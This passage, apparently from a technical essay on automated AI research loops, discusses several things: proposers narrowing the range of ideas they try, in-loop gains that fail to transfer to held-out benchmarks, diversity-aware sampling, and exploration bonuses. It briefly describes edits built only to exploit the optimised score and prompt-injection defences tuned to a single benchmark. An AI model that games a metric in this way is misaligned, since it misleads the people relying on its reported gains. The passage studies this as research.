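By iteration 300, the loops' gains on the score they optimised were 2.0 to 2.6 times their gains on separate benchmarks of related abilities. In the pretraining loop, the loss it optimised fell by 0.142 nats per token, while the loss on other text fell by 0.058.

Even a real improvement may affect benchmarks differently, so He and colleagues checked how well gains normally carried over. When they applied 12 changes already known to work, such as better initialisation, about 93% of the gain carried over. For eight changes designed only to exploit the original score, 11% carried over.

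They also tested a random search that drew edits from a fixed collection the proposer had written at the start. The table compares this search with the ordinary loop. Each held-out gain is the gain inside the loop multiplied by the reported share that carried over.

| Task | Ordinary loop, in-loop gain | Ordinary loop, held-out gain | Random search, in-loop gain | Random search, held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
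| Pretraining (nats) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instructions (percentage points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mathematics (percentage points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt program (percentage points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The ordinary loop gained about twice as much as random search on the score it optimised, but its held-out gains were only 2% to 23% larger than random search's. So most of the apparent benefit from adapting proposals to earlier results did not appear in the held-out results.

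### A remedy with three parts

He and colleagues' remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS), changes which edits the loop tries and sometimes reverses those it has accepted. At each step the proposer writes eight candidates instead of one. DAPS gives a candidate from category c the weight

w = exp(−log p(c) / τ),

where p(c) is the category's share of the last 20 accepted edits. With their setting of τ = 1, this is simply one divided by the share. Suppose half of the recent edits concern the optimizer and one in 20 concerns the architecture. An optimizer candidate has a weight of 2 and an architecture candidate has a weight of 20. If seven of the eight candidates concern the optimizer and one the architecture, the chance of choosing the architecture edit rises from 12.5% to 59%.

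DAPS keeps a memory of the last 200 accepted edits and rejects a candidate if its description is too similar in meaning to any of them, even if the code is different. It checks this before the experiment, so the loop doesn't run a five-minute test on a near-repeat.

The remaining part of DAPS is a validation gate. Every ten iterations, DAPS compares the gain inside the loop with the gain on an audit benchmark hidden from the proposer. If the gap is too large, DAPS restores the last version with an acceptable gap and sends the proposer a message that the recent edits failed the check, without any scores. These restorations happened about 2.7 times per run.

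The gate uses the audit benchmark, so that benchmark is no longer a fully independent test. He and colleagues therefore added a blind benchmark and ran it only after the loop had finished. The table gives averages over the four tasks at iteration 300. The two middle columns show the held-out gain divided by the gain inside the loop.

| Method | In-loop gain (ordinary loop = 1) | Audit ratio | Blind ratio | Groups of edits lost |
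|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Higher temperature | 0.94 | 0.46 | – | 61% |
| Memory penalty from R-Diverse | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 39% |
| Reward for covering more groups | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 34% |
| Audit-based reversion alone | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Category weights and memory | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 28% |
| DAPS | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 21% |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 made each proposal more random but hardly changed which kinds of edit the loop accepted. Reverting edits based on audits removed many that improved only the original score, but the proposer then returned to much the same kinds of edit.

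The row for category weights and memory is the most informative because that version never used the audit benchmark. It kept more kinds of edit than the version with reversion alone, and more of its gains carried over to held-out evaluation. This suggests that narrowing helped cause the gap between in-loop and held-out gains. The full method increased running time by only about 1.4%.

DAPS still depends on the proposer, because weighting cannot select a kind of edit that is missing from all eight candidates. The late edits under DAPS were more varied, but He and colleagues note that the individual edits were not necessarily better.

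### The prior, the prompt and the test for keeping an edit

He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a proposer that starts with strong preferences, a test that favours certain kinds of edit, and a prompt that lists past successes. Text about machine learning contains many examples of learning-rate changes and far fewer of unusual loss functions, so a language model is likely to suggest changing the learning rate. The August agents often used published methods, which fits this explanation.

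Recent models have also had limited success finding techniques they don't already know. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to discover a training technique that was new to them. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published. The test did not measure whether the agents' ideas narrowed over time, but a proposer that starts with familiar ideas has less variety to lose.

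The test for keeping an edit then strengthens the initial preference. Small adjustments to the learning rate often produce small, reliable gains. According to He and colleagues, changing the architecture may improve the program more on average, but the results vary more and the change often makes the program worse. As in the three-direction example, a category's share of the successes depends on how often the proposer suggests it and how often it succeeds. The system in that example trains on its successes. A code-editing loop puts its successes in the prompt instead, and the proposer tends to continue the pattern.

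A prompt can cause lasting but limited narrowing. Suppose 60% of a proposer's ideas are tuning and 40% are structural changes, and the loop accepts tuning ideas at twice the rate of structural ones. Tuning then makes up 75% of the first accepted edits. If the proposer gives equal weight to its original preferences and to the proportions in the record of accepted edits, tuning eventually settles at about 72% of proposals and 84% of accepted edits. If it follows only the proportions in the record, tuning approaches 100%, as it would under repeated distillation.

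In the partial case, removing the record restores the original 60%, because the weights have not changed. A retrained proposer would keep its new preferences even with an empty prompt. Narrowing through context is therefore easier to reverse in principle, but starting a new conversation may not be enough. Every proposal in the August study came from a fresh session, and the agents still converged. They had read the literature survey, the team's leaderboard and a file of their own past attempts.

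Removing those sources can also remove useful information. On sycophancy, agents that couldn't see each other's results closed 17.1% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 23.3% for the full system. Without internet access, agents closed 29.4% with a literature survey and 20.7% without one. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of one condition varied by more than these differences. But these results give no reason to expect isolation alone to improve a search.

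He and colleagues' results only partly support their explanation. They predicted that category weights would reduce narrowing more than the memory, because the weights act directly on the proposer's preferences. But the memory alone cut the loss of groups from 68% to 39%, while the weights alone cut it to 46%. None of their comparisons removed past successes from the prompt, so the size of their effect remains unknown.

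The evidence is clearer on the danger of accepting ideas by a single metric. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark (a test of whether a model follows instructions hidden in its input), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to perfect performance on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. They then ran three teams on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. For each team, the winning method's average change in score on tests the team had not optimised for was close to zero.

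## How a research policy could keep exploring

Research proposers narrow the range of what they propose with or without retraining, so they need some way to keep trying options they currently rate poorly. AlphaZero did this by adding random noise at the root of its search. The noise worked because of four features of board games that research only partly shares.

### Board games and research compared

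| Condition | AlphaZero in chess | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of options | 4,672 encoded moves, with illegal ones set to zero | No list, only rough method families |
| Cheap evaluation | 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds | Often minutes or hours per experiment |
| Values that correct a bad trial | The search drops the move after a few visits | A coding error can look like a bad idea |
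| Clear final result | Loss, draw or win | A clear score, but uncertain value elsewhere |

The most basic difference from board games is that a research policy can't list all its options, so it can't spread noise over every one, as Silver and colleagues could with legal moves. It can still sample them. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) modified MuZero to search only a random sample of moves in each position. In Go, searching 50 sampled moves out of 362 gave almost the same playing strength as searching the full list, in one run per sample size.

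A search over sampled moves can't find a move outside its sample, so Hubert and colleagues added noise to both the distribution that draws the sample and the search's prior. If they had added noise only to the sampling distribution, the method's correction for sampling would have given an unlikely move a tiny prior even after the move was drawn. For research, this means that exploration has to happen before or while the proposer writes its ideas, because reranking eight ideas about attention will not produce one about the optimizer.

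Testing a research idea takes far longer than evaluating a chess position. One of Si and colleagues' pretraining experiments took 25 minutes on eight GPUs. AlphaZero's search would run 30 million simulations in that time, at the speed in the table. AlphaZero also played 44 million training games of chess, so if the noise missed a good opening move in one game, it could still find it in many others. Si and colleagues' proposer tested at most about 10,000 ideas.

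When AlphaZero explores a bad move, it wastes a few simulations but usually has not yet committed to the move in the game. In research, the trial itself uses the most resources, and one failed run is weak evidence about the idea. Juneja and colleagues, whose system can return to an idea after a coding error, conclude that diversity is not enough without a way to inspect failures.

Of these conditions, a clear final result is the one research meets best, at least within the loop, where a validation loss is as definite as a win in a game. But the aim is usually a method that also works on other data or larger models, and the loop's score may not measure that.

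### Random words and random directions

The obvious way to add noise to a language model is to raise its sampling temperature, which makes every word choice more random. Suppose one word decides the direction of a proposal, and an unusual direction has a probability of 0.1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases that to about 1%. Suppose the proposal also contains 100 words where the model gives the right choice a 99% probability and a single wrong alternative 1%. The chance of getting all 100 right falls from 37% to 1%. The unusual direction therefore appears about ten times as often, but usually in a garbled proposal.

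In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked GPT-4o and people for fitness product ideas and sorted the ideas into categories by content. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories its ideas covered from 22 to 23 and the number of category combinations from 89 to 97. People's ideas covered 28 categories and 209 combinations.

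More randomness can reduce variety of meaning. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that conversations between models generally moved furthest from their starting meaning at intermediate temperatures. At a temperature of 2, the conversations became less coherent and their meaning moved less.

Higher token entropy can accompany more varied ideas, but raising it may not be a reliable way to produce them. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that outputs with higher entropy per token also varied more in meaning, and that fine-tuning nearly tripled the strength of this relationship. However, this is a correlation across models, tasks and prompts. An open-ended prompt can raise both quantities, whereas a higher temperature adds randomness without making the prompt more open.

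### Five places to add exploration

The remedies differ in where they act in the loop, which limits what each can achieve.

| Place | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Distinct directions for each agent, personas | The variety may disappear as the search continues |
| Proposal | Verbalised sampling, levels of creativity | The proposer must be able to think of the idea |
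| Experiment budget | Weights for rare categories, reserved trials | Some experiments go to weaker ideas |
| Reward | SPOD, adapter disagreement, the entropic objective | Only sampled ideas can earn a reward |
| Training target | Target pruning, selecting varied answers | It cannot add an idea that nobody tried |

Deng and colleagues varied the starting point by giving each session the persona of an ordinary person. They found that this made sessions differ more from one another but made ideas within a session more alike, because the persona stayed in the prompt. To counter this, they asked the model for short titles, then for changes that made the titles more distinct, and finally for full ideas. With both methods, the model's ideas were more varied than people's.

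How to allocate the experiment budget is a separate decision, because a policy can propose varied ideas that are never tested. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes its gains in hypothesis variety mainly to how the system selected experiments, rather than to how it represented its beliefs. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary evolutionary search lost variety under a fixed testing budget. In that paper, sampling hypotheses in proportion to their quality, instead of concentrating on the best, improved both quality and variety.

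Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, spread effort widely at first and concentrate it as the budget runs out. Their system keeps a tree of research plans and chooses among tested branches with probability proportional to

Q^α, with α = 1 / (fraction of the budget left), up to a limit of 10.

Q is the branch's average reward. If two branches have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, the better one is chosen 67% of the time at the start, 80% with half the budget left and 97% with a fifth left.

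Over eight tasks, this rule had an average reward of 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the best branch, 0.551 for a standard tree-search rule and 0.546 for random choice. These results came from single searches, and random choice won outright on two tasks. With a smaller model and repeated searches, the rule again had the highest average. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), however, replayed recorded experiments on recommender systems in six environments and found that no allocation policy consistently led. The policies included Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each type of experiment and picks the type with the highest draw.

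### Night Science: choosing how far to depart from the familiar

In September 2026, Kargupta and colleagues published a system that lets a model choose how far to depart from a proposal. At each of up to five steps, the model picks an action and usually a creativity level from 1 to 5. The prompt describes the chosen level in a sentence. A level 1 search uses the proposal's core terms, while a level 5 search looks in distant fields. The model can also simulate a debate, with a close colleague at level 1 or experts from remote disciplines at level 5. A third action is to reverse an assumption, which may be a detail of the proposal or a belief held across the field.

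Kargupta and colleagues trained the model on the titles of 4,414 US research grants and tested it on 491 others. They also trained two versions for comparison. In one, the five levels changed only the temperature, from 0 to 1. The other had the same actions but no levels. GPT-5.1 judged whether each proposal was more original than one reconstructed from the funded project.

| Version (eight billion parameters) | Judged more original | Effective number of approaches, out of 7 |
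|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing directly | 2.5% | 5.2 |
| Trained, levels set the temperature | 19.8% | 5.5 |
| Trained, no levels | 46.6% | 6.2 |
| Trained, levels described in words | 56.3% | 6.6 |

Much of the gain comes from training with a choice of actions, and the worded levels add to it. Without training, the worded levels raised originality to only 4.3%. The temperature comparison is limited because it tested nothing above 1, which is an ordinary setting.

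A further reward for steps that opened new directions or contributed to the proposal raised originality to 61.6% but reduced the number of approaches to 6.0, which is possible because proposals can each be unusual and still resemble one another.

An advantage of using worded levels instead of root noise is that they don't need a list of options. But the model learns which levels to choose, so that choice can narrow too, whereas AlphaZero's network doesn't control its noise. If the reward came from experiments, a proposer might learn to stay at level 1 because familiar ideas run more reliably.

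Early in training, the system sometimes replaced the chosen action and level with random ones, and did so less often as training went on. Kargupta and colleagues report that removing these random replacements cut the number of approaches from 6.6 to 5.9. However, their results table lists the version without replacements under the model with the extra reward, which had 6.0 approaches, so the effect may be only 0.1. A research system could keep drawing the level at random throughout training. Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments, so it is unknown whether the more original proposals would have worked.

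### Three regimes of an exploration bonus

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, November 2026) shows how strong an exploration reward must be when a model is trained without an answer key. The model samples several answers to a problem, and training rewards those that agree with the majority. This tends to push all the probability onto the answer that was most common at the start, even if it is wrong.

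Their theory describes three regimes for the answer probabilities on a single problem, depending on the strength of exploration, c. Below a lower boundary, only collapsed policies are stable, so one answer dominates. Above an upper boundary, only policies spread over many answers are stable. Between the boundaries, both are possible, and the starting probabilities determine which one results.

The boundaries have a simple form when an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. For n possible answers, they are

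1/n and n / (4(n − 1)).

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. If one answer leads with a share M below one half and the others are equal, preventing collapse takes a strength above

n · M(1 − M) / (n − 1).

The strength c must exceed 0.18 when the leader has 20% of the probability and 0.27 when it has 40%. Once the leader has half the probability, c must exceed the upper boundary. A strength of 0.2 would therefore protect the first policy but not the second, so preserving exploration takes the least strength early. The boundaries also depend on the reward. For majority voting with ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.36 and 0.77.

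The effect of a bonus for rare answers depends on its size and on whether it is added before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight sampled answers agree and earn a reward of 1 each, while the odd one earns 0. If the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, the odd answer's bonus is c · log 7, or about 1.95c, more than each of the others receives. When the bonus is added before the division, the odd answer has the highest total reward if c exceeds 0.514.

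The standard deviation of those eight rewards is 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges the majority's lead from 1 to about 3.0. A bonus added afterwards is not enlarged, so c must be above 1.55 to overcome the larger lead. For a policy that is still spread out, the predicted threshold after the division is slightly lower, at 1.375.

Hwang and Hwang tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems, with eight answers per group. They chose the problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. The table shows how many problems had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps, excluding those that were close to collapse at the start.

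| Bonus for rare answers | Problems collapsed at c = 0.6 | Predicted threshold | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66–79% | – | – |
| Before the division | 0–2% | 0.514 | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| After the division | 62–77% | 1.375 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

The same bonus, at the same strength, prevented collapse in one position but had almost no effect in the other. This difference appeared in every repeated run. Results from two simpler settings, a small network and a language model answering with single letters, also largely matched the predictions.

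Placing the bonus before the division prevented collapse, raising pass@32 from 56.1% without a bonus to 71.0%, but it lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a separate model picked the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model scored higher than both, at 60.3%, so on these problems the bonus reduced the harm from training on majority votes but did not make the training worthwhile.

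The theory also shows that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot change which answer leads. It keeps the correct answer available, but something else has to identify it, and in research an experiment can do that. The numerical thresholds will not carry over to experimental rewards, but whether the bonus is added before or after the division should matter in any GRPO loop with a novelty bonus. SPOD, for example, applies its correction for method families before the division.

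Hwang and Hwang recommend setting the bonus some way above the lower boundary from the start and tracking each question's leading answer. They also recommend tracking how many samples contain an answer, since a fall in that number can hide collapse. For a research policy, the equivalent number is the share of ideas that run.

### A reserved budget for neglected families

The following design is an illustration, which nobody has tested. A system runs 128 experiments per round and has a list of ten method families. Before each experiment, a separate program draws a family with probability

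q(f) = 0.8 · p(f) + 0.2 / 10,

where p(f) is the proposer's own share for family f. The proposer then writes an idea within that family. The formula resembles AlphaZero's noise, but it acts on research directions.

Each family has at least a 2% chance of being picked in each draw, so a round of 128 draws includes at least about 2.6 ideas from it on average. The chance that a round misses a given family is at most about 7.5% (0.98¹²⁸), and the chance of missing it twice in a row is at most about 0.6%. Fixed quotas of two or three experiments per family would prevent misses altogether.

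Exploration reduces successes most when the proposer has collapsed completely onto one favourite family of ideas. That family then gets 105 experiments per round instead of 128, and the other 23 go to other ideas. If favourites succeed 50% of the time and other ideas 30%, successes fall from 64 to about 59 per round, a loss of 46 over ten rounds.

Suppose one of the nine neglected families yields a discovery in 3% of its trials, like direction C in the first section. Over ten rounds, the reserve has a 54% chance of finding at least one discovery. It finds 0.77 on average, so each would have to be worth about 60 ordinary successes to make up for those the reserve gives up. If all nine families were equally promising, each discovery would need to be worth only about seven. These estimates leave out the value of following up a discovery, which could be most of its value. The reserve makes little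 sense for someone who wants many small improvements, but it may suit a search for one new algorithm.

Training on the exploratory results can make the proposer avoid a rare family even faster. If the proposer gives a family a probability of 0.1%, the reserve tries it about 21 times as often. Most first attempts may fail, and GRPO will count these extra failures against the family if it treats them as the proposer's own choices. The standard correction multiplies each update by the proposer's probability divided by the actual sampling probability, here about 0.05. This removes the distortion, but also nearly all of what the proposer would learn from a discovery.

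It might be better to train the policy to write good ideas within a family, while the outside program keeps control of how often each family is chosen. Training would compare exploratory ideas only with others from the same family, pooled over several rounds because 2.6 ideas are too few for a useful group. The outside program could raise a family's share after a discovery. KataGo's target pruning similarly separates what the search tries from what the network learns. Shared weights would still let some preferences carry over between families.

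### Objections to the reserve

The list of ten families may omit the same approaches that the proposer overlooks, especially if a language model wrote it. Even with a good list, the proposer only has to write something in each family, and it may choose the most familiar idea every time. Setting aside some trials for ideas from people, other models or an open "none of these" category would help, though no list is guaranteed to cover an approach that nobody has thought of.

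Some directions produce good results only after many experiments, and two or three scattered trials per round would not develop them. In AgentX, some experiments combine the results of several earlier ones and become available only after those have run. PrimeScientist's pruning rule could cut off such a direction because it drops a plan whose reward is more than 0.05 below its parent branch's average. The reserve could instead give two families about 13 linked experiments each per round and rotate through all ten families in five rounds. It would use the same number of experiments on average, but each family would go longer between trials.

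A learned judge could also undo the reserve if it is trained on past successes and decides which exploratory ideas to test, because it may reject the same kinds of idea that the proposer neglects. The program should therefore choose at least some ideas at random, including some that the judge rejected. Testing the rejected ideas would also show whether the judge was right to reject them.

Some narrowing is right, and a permanent reserve keeps using trials on bad families. The reserve could shrink as evidence accumulates, but evidence comes slowly. Ruling out a 3% discovery rate with 95% confidence takes about 98 trials without a discovery. At 2.6 trials per round, that is 38 rounds, and failed implementations don't count as trials of the idea.

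### Measuring whether convergence is justified

A research policy could start by recording how many ideas from each family ran correctly and what results they gave. A family with 100 proposals but only three working experiments has barely been tested. Families should also be compared on equal numbers of trials, because the best of 105 ideas will usually beat the best of three by luck alone. It is fairer to repeatedly draw three results at random from the favourite family and compare the best of each draw with the smaller family's best.

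These groupings should depend on content rather than wording. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two different ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 on a common measure of text similarity, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37.

Repeating the whole run with different random seeds can reveal the effects of chance. If the runs settle on different families with similar results, luck probably decided which one survived. If they all settle on the same family, either it is better or the proposer favoured it from the start. Changing the initial shares can help distinguish these explanations, since winning from a small share is stronger evidence that a family is better.

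The most direct way to test whether a policy converged too early is to return to a family of approaches it abandoned, with a capable coding agent, ideas from another source and enough successive experiments to develop them. The results should be evaluated with tests from outside the search loop. If the family then produces something better than the policy's favourite, the convergence was premature. Repeated failure in a trial of that size would make the case for abandoning the family much stronger.
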